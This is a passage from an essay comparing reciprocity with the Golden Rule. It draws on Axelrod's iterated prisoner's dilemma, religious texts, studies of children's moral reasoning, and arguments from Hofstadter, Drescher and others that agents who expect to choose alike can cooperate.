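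Soldiers in the trenches of the First World War had a high *w*, meaning they were likely to meet the same opponents again, because the same small units faced each other for long periods. Axelrod describes how, between the big battles, each side avoided doing the other much harm as long as the other held back too. The two sides did not have to like each other to do this. A British officer who took over a quiet sector from the French learned that they fired two shots for every one that came over, but never fired first.

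Cheating can be stable as well. If everyone else leaves empty boxes, anyone who starts filling hers loses by it. A small group of people who play tit for tat can still start cooperation if they deal with one another often enough. With a 0.9 chance of another round, each of them gets 30 points from a fellow member and 9 from a cheat, while cheats get 10 from each other. The group scores higher than the cheats if about one in twenty of its members' meetings is with another member.

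Many everyday favours are simpler than the trade at the crossroads. Suppose that in each round two people can help each other, at a cost *c* to the helper and with a larger benefit *b* to the person helped. A person who keeps helping a tit-for-tat partner gets *b* − *c* each time, for a total of (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*). If she stops helping for good, she gets *b* once and nothing afterwards. Helping pays better when (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) is more than *b*, which simplifies to

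*w* > *c*/*b*.

In this game the alternating plan has the same threshold, because a refusal saves *c* today but loses a benefit *b* that would have come tomorrow with probability *w*. If two colleagues can each save the other 40 minutes by giving up 10, repayment is enough to keep them helping as long as the chance of another round is above one in four. For the traveller on the empty road, *w* is zero, so repayment gives no reason to help, however small *c* is.

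### Reputation

Axelrod deliberately left reputation out of his basic game, so his players knew only how their current partner had treated them. In a village, people also hear how their neighbours have treated others, which makes indirect reciprocity possible.

Suppose that people meet each partner only once, and that everyone helps except when they know that the partner refuses to help others. Let *q* be the chance that a partner knows a person's record. Someone who always helps gets *b* − *c* from each meeting on average. Someone who never helps pays nothing and gets *b* only from partners who have not heard about him, which averages (1 − *q*)*b*. Helping pays better when *b* − *c* is more than (1 − *q*)*b*, and this simplifies to

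*q* > *c*/*b*.

The condition is the same as before, except that the chance of knowing the other person's record replaces the chance of meeting again. The colleagues never need to meet twice if more than a quarter of the people they deal with know how they have behaved.

This optimistic account of gossip assumes that what people hear is true and that they can tell a mean refusal from a justified one. If villagers hear only that Flanders refused to lend Simpson a ladder, and not that Simpson had broken three, Flanders may lose his good name for following the rule of repayment.

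### One mistake and how to repair it

Two tit-for-tat players keep cooperating until something goes wrong. Suppose that in week 10 Ben's eggs fall off his bicycle, and Ana finds an empty box. In week 11 she leaves an empty box in return, while Ben, who received apples in week 10, leaves a full one. In week 12 Ben copies her empty box and Ana copies his full one. They alternate like this indefinitely, each getting 5 one week and 0 the next, for an average of 2.5 a week instead of the 3 they could have had. If a second accident happens in a week when only one of them was going to fill a box, both boxes are empty from then on, and they each get 1 a week until another accident breaks the pattern.

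In the first tournament, a program called Joss played tit for tat but defected unprovoked about one time in ten. In a game Axelrod shows between Joss and the real tit for tat, Joss defected without cause in the sixth round, which set off alternating retaliation. It did so again in the twenty-fifth, and from then on both programs defected in every round. Joss finished with 241 points and tit for tat with 236. Axelrod compares this echoing retaliation with family feuds in Albania and the Middle East, some of which have lasted for decades.

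One remedy is to forgive some defections. Suppose Ana and Ben each forgive a random third of the empty boxes they receive and fill their own anyway. Each time one of them would have retaliated, there is a one-in-three chance that the quarrel ends, so a single accident leads to two retaliations on average before they go back to trading.

They might want to forgive more than that, but a cheat could then take advantage. Suppose Ana alternates again and Ben forgives a share *f* of her empty boxes. In the week she cheats, she gets 5. The next week she fills her box and gets 3 if he has forgiven her and 0 if he has not. Her average is (5 + 3*f*)/2, which exceeds the 3 she would get from honest trade when *f* is above 1/3. Ben can therefore forgive at most a third of her empty boxes without making it profitable to cheat him, given these payoffs and no end to the trading in sight. In the simpler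 helping game the limit is 1 − *c*/*b*, which is three-quarters for the two colleagues. People can forgive more when help takes little to give and is worth a lot to receive.

Axelrod recommended the stricter policy of returning "only nine-tenths of a tit for a tat". If this means letting one defection in ten pass, an accident would lead to nine retaliations on average. Plain tit for tat may also handle mistakes better than Ana and Ben's quarrel suggests. When Axelrod reran the first tournament with a 1 per cent chance that players would misread any move, tit for tat still won, partly because a second misreading often ended the retaliation started by the first.

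### Axelrod's objection to the Golden Rule

Axelrod also asked whether tit for tat is a moral strategy. He compared it with the Golden Rule, which he called perhaps the most widely accepted moral standard. He thought that in the prisoner's dilemma the rule seems to require a player to always cooperate, because each player wants the other to cooperate.

He objected that this invites exploitation. If Ben fills his box whatever Ana does, she can leave hers empty every week and get 5 points instead of 3. It can also hurt other people, since Ana may try the same thing on the next person she trades with, and the rest of the community then has to reform her. The scores support him. Among people who all play tit for tat, someone who cooperates unconditionally gets the same 3 points a week as everyone else, so nothing stops unconditional cooperators from becoming common. If a cheat then arrives, she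 can exploit many people, and only the tit-for-tat players will retaliate.

Axelrod concluded that reciprocity is a better foundation for morality than unconditional cooperation, though he did not claim that it was a very high one. He admitted that tit for tat has a "slightly unsavory taste" because it insists on an eye for an eye, but he thought that people with no authority to protect them might have nothing better. He pointed out that players who use tit for tat ask for no more than they are willing to concede to others.

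This is a good argument against unconditional cooperation, but the Golden Rule probably doesn't require that. Axelrod supports his reading by saying that you would really prefer the other player to let you get away with some defections. But as with Karl and Mia, the better question is whether Ben now wants Ana to go on filling her boxes in the case where he is the one leaving his empty. Many people would say no. They would think it fair for her to stop, and some would be grateful to anyone who stopped them before cheating became a habit. If that is Ben's answer, he can stop filling Ana's box without breaking the rule. He also has to imagine being the next person Ana will cheat, who would presumably want him to do something about her.

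Axelrod's reading is easier to defend if we use Hare's version of the rule, which gives the other person's preferences full weight. Suppose Ben counts Ana's points as much as his own. When she leaves an empty box, they get 5 points between them if he fills his and only 2 if he does not. So in any single week he should fill his box even if she cheats. His reason to stop has to come from the effect on later weeks and on other people, because Ana will probably cheat more if nobody resists. If both of them counted the other's points as much as their own, neither would be tempted to cheat, and they would not be in a prisoner's dilemma.

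A follower of the Golden Rule may end up treating a cheat much as a tit-for-tat player would, but must consider more than the cheat's last move. When Ben's box turns up empty in week 10, Ana can ask herself what she would want if her own apples had fallen into a ditch. She would probably want Ben to ask what had happened, and asking him the same would save them both a long quarrel. But the rule does not specify how many empty boxes she should overlook, and if she is harsh enough to want no second chances for herself, she can consistently refuse to give Ben one.

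### Six cases compared

The table compares repayment in kind with the Golden Rule, using Gensler's version and assuming a person with fairly ordinary wishes.

| Case | Repayment in kind | Golden Rule |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger never met again | No reason to help, unless someone who matters will hear of it | Help, if you would want help in the stranger's place |
| A wrong that nobody can detect | No reason to hold back, unless the victim once did you a favour | Do not do it, if you are unwilling for others to do it to you unseen |
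| An infant | Little reason to care for it, beyond the hope of a return many years later | Care for it, as you want people to have cared for you |
| A person not yet born | No reason, because this person has done nothing for you and never will | Leave behind what you would want earlier people to have left you |
| A past wrongdoer | Return the harm, or withhold help until he behaves better | Refuse or punish him only in ways you would accept if you had done the same |
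| An ordinary trading partner | Deal honestly while he does so and more trade is likely | Deal honestly |

Repayment in kind and the Golden Rule agree most closely on how to treat a trading partner, and much of ordinary life resembles that case. Axelrod mentions diamond dealers who exchange millions of dollars' worth of goods on a verbal pledge and a handshake. He also cites a large manufacturer of packaging materials that checked its records and found it had no legally binding contract for two-thirds of its orders. These people could rely on one another because they expected to trade again, could see whether the other side had kept its word, and could take their business elsewhere if it had not.

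If one of those conditions is missing, the two rules can diverge, as they may in the case of the stranger's purse. Whether reciprocity rules out an undetectable wrong depends on whether people repay because of past help or to secure future help. If the man in the ditch had once lent the traveller money, Gouldner's norm would forbid the traveller to rob him, even unseen. A traveller who repays only to keep future favours coming would not have that reason to refrain.

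Natural selection can explain a parent's care for an infant, since it can favour helping one's own offspring whether or not they ever repay the help. That explanation does not cover a stranger's care for a foundling. Theories that base justice on mutual advantage have the same difficulty with people who cannot contribute.

Under the Golden Rule, someone whose ancestors left him a desert has a reason to plant trees for his descendants, because he knows what it is like to inherit a desert. He would owe them nothing if the argument for planting were that earlier generations planted trees for us. That argument appeals to a kind of repayment, although the repayment goes to later generations instead of the people who gave.

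Repayment in kind and the Golden Rule can also differ in how they treat people outside the exchange. Two firms that keep their prices high, each trusting the other to do the same, are reciprocating successfully at their customers' expense. The Golden Rule would require their directors to imagine being the customers.

In a more disturbing example from Axelrod, a town has eighty people with green labels and twenty with blue ones. Everybody plays tit for tat within their own group and always defects against the other. If the future matters enough, no individual can gain by changing strategy, because the other group won't return any cooperation. Both groups lose by this, but the Blues lose far more, since most of the people they meet are Greens. If everyone meets everyone else equally often, a Green will average about 2.6 points a round once the pattern has settled and a Blue about 1.4. A Green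 who looks only at how Blues treat him will keep finding his hostility justified. If he imagines being a Blue, he has a reason to cooperate first, although he will probably lose points by doing so.

Honest trade can stop being profitable. Axelrod quotes a business writer who says that when a manufacturer is close to bankruptcy, even its best customers begin to refuse to pay, claiming that the goods were faulty or late. They may have paid promptly for years, but they no longer expect to need the manufacturer. A customer who follows the Golden Rule will still pay for the goods she received, because if her own business were failing, she would want her customers to pay her.

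## How religious texts and children's reasoning separate the rule from repayment

Gensler and Axelrod wrote about the Golden Rule long after people had begun to teach it. Its first teachers might still have meant it as a rule of repayment, and many people who learn it today might understand it that way. Ancient texts give some evidence of what the first teachers meant, and psychologists' interviews with children give some evidence of how learners understand the rule.

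### Love of enemies in Luke

In the Gospel of Luke, the Golden Rule appears in Jesus's Sermon on the Plain. Clooney (2025), in *Loving Your Enemies at the Beginning of Lent, 2025*, counts eight commands before it. Jesus tells his listeners to love their enemies, do good to those who hate them, bless those who curse them and pray for those who abuse them. If someone hits them on one cheek, they should offer the other, and if someone takes their coat, they should give up their shirt too. They should give to every beggar and not ask for their goods back from anyone who takes them.

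Right after stating the rule, Jesus asks his listeners what credit they deserve for loving people who love them, since even sinners do that. He asks the same about helping people who help them and lending to people who will repay them. He tells them to love their enemies instead and lend without hoping for anything back, because God too is "kind to the ungrateful and the wicked", a phrase that America's *Love Your Enemies* (2007) connects with Psalm 103. A listener who had taken the rule as advice to repay favours would then have heard Jesus belittle that conduct.

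This order is also a problem for Puka, whose Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article clearly distinguishes the rule from turning the other cheek. They may be different precepts, but Luke puts them only two verses apart. Matthew moves the rule away from the verses about enemies, to the end of the main part of the Sermon on the Mount. Konradt (2025), in *Matthew's Placement of the Golden Rule*, thinks the connection survives the move. Matthew makes the rule a summary of the Law and the Prophets, so it covers everything Jesus has taught about them, including the verses against retaliation.

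The best evidence in Luke for some kind of return is Jesus's promise of a great reward to those who love their enemies. A few verses later, he tells his listeners to give and says that they will receive. Someone who obeyed for the sake of the reward would be acting partly out of self-interest. But the reward comes from God, and the enemy does not have to earn the kindness or repay it.

### Dihle's history of the rule

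The German classicist Albrecht Dihle nevertheless argued, in *Die Goldene Regel* (1962), that the rule grew out of retaliation. According to Topel's *The Tarnished Golden Rule (Luke 6:31)* (1998), Dihle took retribution to be the oldest norm and "an eye for an eye" to be its harshest form. People gradually softened it, partly because forgiveness came to matter more and partly because life is too uncertain to predict when retribution will come. Dihle counted the Golden Rule among the softer forms. People usually get back what they give, so a prudent person starts by giving what he would like to get. Dihle found the earliest trace of the rule in the Greek historian Herodotus and thought that Jews later took it over from the Greeks.

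If this is right, Luke has put a maxim of prudent exchange in the middle of a speech against exchange. The Greek verb *poieite* can be a command, "do", or a description, "you do", and Dihle solves the problem by reading it as a description. On this reading, Jesus first observes that people treat others as they would like others to treat them, and then tells his disciples to do better.

Without some signal, few of Luke's readers would have taken the rule as a contrast to the commands around it. Kirk (2003), in *'Love Your Enemies,' the Golden Rule, and Ancient Reciprocity (Luke 6:27-35)*, reports the objection that Luke uses no word such as "but" to mark the contrast. He adds that ancient moral teachers used maxims as accepted premises, so an audience would have expected this one to support the surrounding commands. Paul Hoffmann kept the rule as a command but thought Luke had deliberately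 set it next to the harder sayings to discourage his wealthier readers from doing favours only for friends of their own class. Kirk replies that the rule was already in the material Luke was using.

Topel's main objection is that retaliation responds to what another person has done, so anyone who practises it has to know who did what first. The Golden Rule can guide a first act towards someone who has done nothing. When it guides a response, as with Simpson and the ladders, the other person's past conduct is one of the facts to imagine and does not set the amount to return.

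Dihle's history is more believable for some of the Greek material. In *Plato's Brush with the Golden Rule* (1993), Wattles finds the rule ambiguous in Plato's world because people associated it with the popular practice of helping friends and harming enemies. Scholars have also listed several sentences as forerunners of the rule that are actually about repayment. One is Xenophon's advice on repaying a debt of gratitude: "try to be to him what he has been to you." Topel excludes such sentences, then claims that nobody before Jesus stated the positive rule as a general maxim. That claim depends on a very strict definition. He also excludes Seneca's "Let us so give as we would wish to receive," partly because it covers only giving.

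Even a correct history of the rule would not settle what it means, since people can keep a form of words and stop using it for its old purpose. The German debate, like the English one, also uses the word for reciprocity in two senses. Dihle objected that the rule judges all conduct by *Gegenseitigkeit*, or reciprocity, by which he meant getting back what one gives. The philosopher Hans Reiner, whose work Wattles describes in *A principle of sensitivity and respect*, insisted in 1948 that the rule differs from repaying good with good and evil with evil. Yet he called one of its three forms the rule of *Gegenseitigkeit*, by which he meant that people should treat others in the way they recognise as right when others are treating them.

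### Ricoeur's correction

The French philosopher Paul Ricoeur agreed with Dihle that the rule and the love of enemies are in tension. He said the rule follows a "logic of equivalence", in which each side's treatment of the other balances, while the love of enemies follows a "logic of superabundance", in which people give without measuring. He worried that someone who begins by treating others as he would like them to treat him may slide into treating them well so that they will do the same, as in the Latin maxim *do ut des*. He thought the command to love enemies corrects this tendency by telling people to give because God has already given to them, so they need not look for a return.

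Unlike Dihle, Ricoeur did not want to read Jesus as rejecting the rule. In *The Golden Rule* (1990), he assumes that it is the basic rule of morality and favours a more positive reading of Luke's verse. He also thought that love of enemies could not replace the rule, because no court could work by giving people more than they are due.

Topel accuses Ricoeur of a plain mistranslation, writing "as you expect that others would do" instead of "as you wish that others would do". He says that the Greek verb never means "expect", and that Luke uses a different verb three verses later for lenders who hope for repayment. This is a strong point about what the sentence means, but Ricoeur's worry is partly about how people use the rule, and people can misuse even a correct translation. For example, a shop that trains its staff to smile at customers as they would like to be smiled at may only want the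 customers to come back.

His remedy, "Give because you have received", removes the hope of a future return but still bases giving on an earlier benefit, like the argument that we should plant trees because earlier generations planted them for us. The traveller who stops because he would want help if he were in the ditch would have a reason to stop even if nobody had ever given him anything.

Ricoeur's own philosophy suggests that the equivalence in the rule is between persons. According to Wattles, *Oneself as Another* starts from the fact that anyone who acts has some power over the person affected. The rule calls for reciprocity because these roles are reversible, and each agent can also suffer what others do. This kind of reciprocity is much closer to role reversal than to trade.

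Kirk thinks both sides have been too quick to treat reciprocity as a morally inferior element in the passage. He argues that it is basic to Luke's ethic, and compares Luke's commands with Greek and Roman customs of giving, as Aristotle and Seneca described them. Topel may narrow the gap by distinguishing two meanings of *do ut des*, "I give in order that you may give" and "I give, and as a result you give". A disciple who feeds his enemy may hope that they will become friends, which would be a return of a sort. But he would still be breaking the command if he stopped feeding him because the friendship was slow to come.

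### Consideration and repayment in the *Analects*

Confucius, unlike Luke, left separate advice on repayment, which makes his view easier to establish. In *Analects* 15.24, he gave Zigong the word *shu*. Wattles (1996), in *A Confucian path from conscientiousness to spontaneity*, explains that the character combines "like" or "as" with "mind/heart", which suggests being of like mind with another person.

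In another passage, 14.34 in many editions, somebody asks Confucius about repaying injury with kindness. Confucius asks what one would then repay kindness with, and recommends repaying kindness with kindness and injury with justice. The Chinese text here uses *bao*, which means to repay. So Confucius had a word for repayment, but he gave a different one when Zigong asked for one word to live by.

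Topel infers from this passage that Confucius did not extend *shu* to enemies. That may be true, but it does not follow from the passage. A person can answer an injury with justice and still treat the offender only in ways he would accept if he had caused the injury. Confucius also told another disciple to treat everyone he met away from home like a great guest, and gave the negative rule in the same answer. He added that no one would then complain about the disciple, so he was willing to mention a benefit.

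When Zigong claimed to live by the Golden Rule, Confucius told him that it was beyond him. Confucius probably would not have said this about returning favours, since Zigong could presumably do that.

*The Doctrine of the Mean*, a later Confucian classic, applies the rule to people of different rank. A man should serve his father as he would require his son to serve him, and his prince as he would require his subordinates to serve him. Each case involves three parties. The man uses what he would require of his son to decide how to treat his father, so he is not reciprocating what either has done for him.

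### Masters and slaves in Seneca

The master in Seneca's Letter 47 also considers how he would want a superior to treat him, and then treats his slave that way. Topel objects that he can do this and still be condescending, which is a fair objection but concerns equality rather than repayment. The master's reason does not depend on how well the slave has served or on anything the slave might do for him.

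One of Seneca's appeals sounds more self-interested. When an imagined reader protests that he has no master, Seneca replies that he may yet have one, since Hecuba, the queen of Troy, was old when she became a slave. This gives the reader a motive to take the exercise seriously, but no reason to expect that the slave he treats well today will be able to protect him then. Seneca too expressed the idea of repayment separately from the rule, quoting in Letter 94 the maxim "Expect from another what you have done to another."

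### What children make of the rule

Young children seem to hear the rule as repayment. *Empathic Morality and the Golden Rule*, a chapter of the business book *The Moral Advantage*, says that if you explain the rule to some five-year-olds and ask them to repeat it, most will say something like "Do back to other people what they do to you." This is weaker evidence than a count of children's answers, but it fits what psychologists have found about how children reason.

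The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget questioned children about stories and everyday quarrels for *The Moral Judgment of the Child* (1932). The youngest tended to call hitting back naughty because adults forbid it. As children grew older, they became increasingly convinced that it was fair to return exactly the blows they had received. Some then came to prefer forgiveness to revenge, and one ten-year-old boy explained that there is no end to revenge.

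Piaget described this as a move from reciprocity as a fact to reciprocity as an ideal. Children first get used to the balance of blow for blow. Later they ask which ways of behaving could stay mutual indefinitely, and then "do as you would be done by" replaces crude equality. Dihle later proposed something like this for the ancient world, with the rule developing out of retaliation. But Piaget's account also implies that a child who arrives at the rule has stopped thinking in terms of retaliation.

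The American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg extended this work to adolescents. *Kohlberg's Stages of Moral Development* (Crain, 1985) describes his first sample as 72 boys aged 10, 13 and 16 from middle- and lower-class families in Chicago. Kohlberg gave each boy a series of dilemmas, the best known of which involves a druggist who charges $2,000 for a dose of a drug that cost him $200 to make. Heinz, whose wife is dying, can raise only half the price, and he breaks in and steals the drug. Kohlberg was less interested in whether a boy approved of the theft than in his reasons, which Kohlberg sorted into six stages. Other judges independently scored a sample of the answers and largely agreed with him.

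Boys at Kohlberg's second stage reason in terms of deals. Some say Heinz should steal the drug for his wife "because she might return the favor some day". Children at this stage take the Golden Rule to mean that they should hit anyone who hits them. At the third stage, which children usually reach as they enter their teens, they talk about love, trust and good motives. One young man at the fifth stage said that Heinz should save even a stranger, because the value of a life means any life. The boys who counted on a returned favour would have had no reason to agree.

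Kohlberg (1968) put the Golden Rule itself at the sixth and highest stage, next to Kant's categorical imperative. People at this stage would settle the dilemma by taking each person's role in turn. If the druggist imagined that he might be the dying wife, he would see that her life matters more than his property.

This last part of the theory has the least evidence behind it. Kohlberg and his colleagues found nobody who reasoned consistently at the sixth stage, and by 1983 he had stopped scoring it. He also took its idea of justice from philosophers such as Kant and Rawls, so the fact that people he would have placed there accept role reversal is not a discovery. Macmillan's *Children's Moral Values* lists further criticisms. The psychologist Carol Gilligan argued in 1982 that a theory built on interviews with boys may have undervalued care and relationships. People in cultures that put family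 loyalty first might avoid high-scoring answers without being any less mature. Kohlberg also seems to have underestimated how moral children can be in their own way.

These criticisms matter less for the narrower finding about deals. A boy who says Heinz's wife might return the favour is thinking about repayment, whatever stage he is at and whether or not a higher stage exists.

The five-year-old who says "do back" has misunderstood the Golden Rule, and an adult can show him so by repeating it. But interviews can't settle whether he would be wrong to live by his own version. Kohlberg believed that later stages of moral reasoning are also better, but he needed philosophical arguments for that, because people can also grow more cynical with age without cynicism being correct. The ancient texts can't settle the question either. Even if Jesus and Confucius both meant something other than repayment,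 Axelrod could still be right that people with no authority to protect them do better to repay.

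## Cooperation based on expecting others to choose alike

Axelrod's case for returning like for like depends on the chance of another round. In 1983 the American cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter invited him to play the prisoner's dilemma once, and Axelrod defected without qualms. Hofstadter thought this was a mistake. He believed perfectly rational players would cooperate even in a single game, because each could expect the others to reason the same way. If he was right, a kind of reciprocity could work without anyone responding to what others had done, and it might lead even self-interested people to something like the Golden Rule.

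### Hofstadter's letter to twenty friends

In *Metamagical Themas*, Hofstadter (1985) describes sending the same letter to twenty friends, including Axelrod. Each friend had to choose, without consulting anyone, whether to cooperate or defect, and that one choice applied to their games with all nineteen others. The payoffs were the same as Ana and Ben's at the crossroads, but in dollars. Each friend would get $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected. Hofstadter asked them to make as much money for themselves as they could.

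Hofstadter hoped the players would see that reasoning leads every rational person to the same answer. Two schoolchildren in different states who correctly divide 507 by 13 will both get 39, although neither influences the other. He argued that, in the same way, if reason settles what to do in the game, all rational players will do it. They will then get $57 each if they cooperate or $19 each if they defect, and since everyone prefers $57, everyone should cooperate. Hofstadter called people superrational if they reason like this and rely on one another to do so.

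He denied that this involved any magic. If a child notices her mistake and changes her answer from 49 to 39, her belief about the answers in the other children's sealed envelopes changes, but the answers themselves stay the same.

Fourteen friends defected and got $43 each, while the six who cooperated got $15 each. Hofstadter thought some of the six had cooperated for the wrong reasons. One did not want an international journal to record him as a defector, and another had tossed a coin. Scott Buresh, who defected, came closer to the reasoning Hofstadter wanted. He noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, guessed that the others felt the same, and so expected six or seven cooperators. But he treated that number as fixed and worked out that he would earn more by defecting.

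The result shows that clever people do not all reason alike about this game, but Hofstadter's claim about ideal reasoners could still be true. A more serious problem is that his argument establishes only that such reasoners will all make the same choice. If defecting is the rational choice, they will all defect, and none of them will get the $57, even if they wish that cooperating were rational.

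### How alike the players must be

Real players can seldom be certain of choosing alike. Suppose Ana and Ben trade on one Saturday only, and Ana thinks that, whichever choice she makes, there is a probability *p* that Ben has made the same one. If she fills her box, she gets 3 points when he has done the same and nothing otherwise, so she expects 3*p*. If she leaves it empty, she gets 1 when he has done the same and 5 otherwise, so she expects *p* + 5(1 − *p*), which is 5 − 4*p*. Filling the box has the higher expectation when

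3*p* > 5 − 4*p*, or *p* > 5/7.

That is about 71 per cent. If *p* is 80 per cent, she expects 2.4 points from honesty and 1.8 from cheating. If *p* is 60 per cent, she expects 1.8 points from honesty and 2.6 from cheating.

It is hard to say how high *p* should be for ordinary people. Suppose Ana thinks every possible share of honest people among those like her and Ben, from none to all, is equally likely. If she treats her own choice as a first sample, the chance that the next person will choose as she does is two-thirds. This is just short of 5/7, so she should cheat. She would need some special reason to think that Ben's mind works like hers to reach a different answer.

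### The causal objection

Evidential decision theorists, who judge a choice by the outcome one should expect after learning one has made it, can accept this calculation. Causal decision theorists judge a choice only by what it can cause, and they think *p* is the wrong number to use. By the time Ana decides, Ben has either filled his box or left it empty, and cheating leaves her better off in both cases.

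They can agree that Ana's honesty would be good news about Ben, but they don't think this gives her a reason to be honest. People carrying umbrellas are evidence of rain, but a farmer can't end a drought by carrying one. Hofstadter's friend Sidney Nagel lost sleep because he wanted to cooperate but could not see how his choice would affect anyone else's.

The objection is convincing when Ana merely treats herself as a sample of the population, but less so when she plays against an exact copy of herself in exactly the same situation. She can then be sure that the boxes will match, and if both copies follow the advice to cheat, each gets 1 point instead of 3. A causal theorist can answer that each copy did as well as she could given what the other had done. That is true, but both would have scored higher if neither had acted on that reasoning.

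### Drescher's route to the Golden Rule

In his book *Good and Real* (2006), the computer scientist Gary Drescher tried to show that we sometimes have reason to act for the sake of things we cannot cause. He set out the main steps of his argument in a 2009 talk, *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*.

Drescher starts by describing choice as a process in which an agent works out what would be true if it took each available action, then takes the one whose result it prefers. This process really happens even if the universe is deterministic, just as adding up a list of numbers really happens even though the numbers already determine the total.

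He then argues that "what would be the case" if someone acted includes more than the effects of the act. Suppose the universe is deterministic and Drescher wishes, on a whim, that its state a billion years ago had been one that leads to his raising his right hand today. If he raises his hand, the past state was of that kind. Raising it doesn't change or cause the past, but it would be silly to keep his hand down just because the past is fixed.

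The next step is Newcomb's problem, which has divided philosophers for decades. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque one holds either $1 million or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A very reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted that you would take only that box. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, people who take only the opaque box get $990,000 on average, and people who take both get $11,000. Drescher concludes that you should take only the opaque box, even though your choice cannot change what is in it.

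Drescher also considers a version in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor fills the large box only if it predicts that you would take that box alone on seeing the million inside. Drescher thinks you should leave the $1,000 even when you can see the million. He admits that this is shockingly counterintuitive, but argues that people who would take both boxes never get to see the million.

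Drescher applies the same reasoning to a single prisoner's dilemma between two players who both know how to find the right answer. If cooperating is right for one of them, it is right for the other, so each can cooperate for the sake of what the other would then do. With his payoffs of $100, $99, $1 and nothing, cooperation has the higher expected payoff when *p* exceeds 50/99, just over one half, so his example makes cooperation look much easier to justify than Hofstadter's does.

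In the last step he separates the person we help from the person whose choice resembles ours. The traveller on the empty road can stop for the sake of what other travellers would do if they found *him* in a ditch. Suppose that stopping costs him *c*, that rescue is worth *b*, and that he is as likely to need help one day as to be asked for it. Let *r* be the difference his choice makes to how likely he should think it that others would stop for him. If he would put that chance at 60 per cent on stopping and at 30 per cent on walking past, *r* is 0.3. Stopping has the higher expectation when *rb* is more than *c*, or

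*r* > *c*/*b*.

This has the same form as the conditions for helping someone we may meet again and for helping in order to protect our reputation. In those cases, the traveller's help could cause somebody to help him later. Here, his help only gives him evidence about people like himself, and the stranger may die without finding out who stopped.

Drescher rightly remarks that this is "beginning to sound a little like the Golden Rule". But his rule, unlike Gensler's, requires a prediction. Carol, selling her faulty car, would have to predict whether other sellers would be honest with her if she were honest with Jim.

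The argument also depends heavily on the transparent boxes. For example, an old man on his last journey might have survived an accident years ago because somebody stopped, and he will never need help on the road again. Drescher would tell him to stop for the sake of that past help, because if people like him would not stop in his position, he should not have expected anyone to stop for him. Ricoeur would also have told him to give because he had received, but as a response to a gift, not as a means of having received it.

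*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) describes a related difficulty for a line of players, each of whom can give the next person $5 or keep $2. If nobody knows their place in the line, each can reason that the person before them will probably choose as they do, and so give. If they know their places, the first player keeps the money because nobody is before her. The second player, expecting this, has no reason to give either, and later players can reason the same way. Successive generations deciding whether to plant trees face much the same problem, except that probably none of them knows of a first generation. Oesterheld thinks players could avoid the problem by committing to give before they learn their places.

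Drescher acknowledged that he offered intuitions instead of a formal theory, which he hoped Eliezer Yudkowsky and others would supply. He also knew of no satisfactory account of how far the argument holds for people who are only partly rational. Tom Clark (2006), in a review titled *Good and Real*, admired the book but said the argument had not become intuitive to him on a first reading. *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, an introduction to later work on this kind of cooperation, notes that the link between agents' choices weakens as the agents become more different. Drescher's reasoning is therefore strongest between near copies and much weaker between strangers.

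### Caring what would happen if everyone did the same

Economists have also modelled people who cooperate without expecting others to choose alike. In *Homo Moralis*, Alger and Weibull (2013) describe a person who cares both about her own payoff and about doing what would be right, in terms of payoffs, if everyone else did the same. If she gives the second concern weight *k*, she values an action at (1 − *k*) times the payoff she actually gets plus *k* times the payoff she would get if everyone acted as she does. A person with *k* = 0 is the selfish *Homo oeconomicus* of economics textbooks, and one with *k* = 1 is *Homo kantiensis*, named after Kant, whose own test was what we can will as a universal law.

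If Ana is such a person, she values the outcomes at the crossroads like this:

| | Ben leaves a full box | Ben leaves an empty box |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana leaves a full box** | 3 | 3*k* |
| **Ana leaves an empty box** | 5 − 4*k* | 1 |

If Ben is honest, honesty is at least as good for her as cheating when 3 ≥ 5 − 4*k*, which means *k* must be at least 1/2. If he cheats, the condition is 3*k* ≥ 1, so *k* must be at least 1/3. Once *k* reaches 1/2, she can therefore do no better than be honest, whatever Ben does. The causal objection does not apply to her, because she takes Ben's choice as given and still prefers to be honest.

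When *k* is between 1/3 and 1/2, she does the reverse of tit for tat, which hardly anybody would call moral. At 0.4, for example, she fills her box if she knows that Ben has cheated and leaves it empty if she knows that he has been honest. At higher values of *k*, a larger reward can also make her cheat. If *k* is 1/2 and the reward for cheating an honest partner rises from 5 to 6, cheating is worth 3.5 to her and honesty 3. Someone who thought she had a duty not to cheat would not usually change her mind for one more point.

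Alger and Weibull derived this person's preferences by asking which preferences would survive if people with more successful ones became more common and nobody could see what anyone else preferred. They found that a mixture of selfishness and morality is stable, and that its *k* depends on how strongly people tend to meet others who share their preferences. Cooperators do better if they often meet other cooperators, as Axelrod's small groups of tit-for-tat players did. This could explain why people care about what would happen if everyone did the same, but it doesn't show that they ought to.

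The economist John Roemer used a similar idea to define a Kantian equilibrium, in which nobody would gain if everybody changed what they do in the same way. In an ordinary equilibrium, by contrast, nobody would gain by changing alone. A fisherman deciding whether to catch a tenth more fish asks whether he would be better off if the whole fleet did the same, and asking this will often keep him from overfishing.

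### Experiments on "what if everybody did that?"

Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020), in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, tested whether people judge actions in a similar way. They proposed that we judge an action by what would happen if everyone felt free to do it, rather than if everyone actually did it. For example, it would be terrible if everybody became a dentist, but nothing bad happens when everybody feels free to become one, because few people want to.

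They concentrated on cases in which a few people can do something harmlessly but many people cannot. Their first study described various wrongs and offered four explanations of why each was wrong. For cases such as taking more fish than a lake can sustain, 77 per cent of responses accepted the explanation that the outcome would be bad if everyone did it, 32 per cent that the action was unfair, 20 per cent that it had harmed someone, and 9 per cent that the person could have helped more people. For ordinary harms, such as hitting someone, 52 per cent accepted the "everyone" explanation and 90 per cent accepted that somebody got hurt.

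Choosing an explanation from a list shows only that people recognise a good one, so the later studies asked for moral judgments instead. In one study, John is among twenty people on holiday who fish in the same lake, and a new hook would let him catch many more fish. Nothing bad happens if fewer than three people use it, but the fish will die out if more than seven do. The researchers varied how many of the others wanted to use the hook, and asked whether it was acceptable for John to use it.

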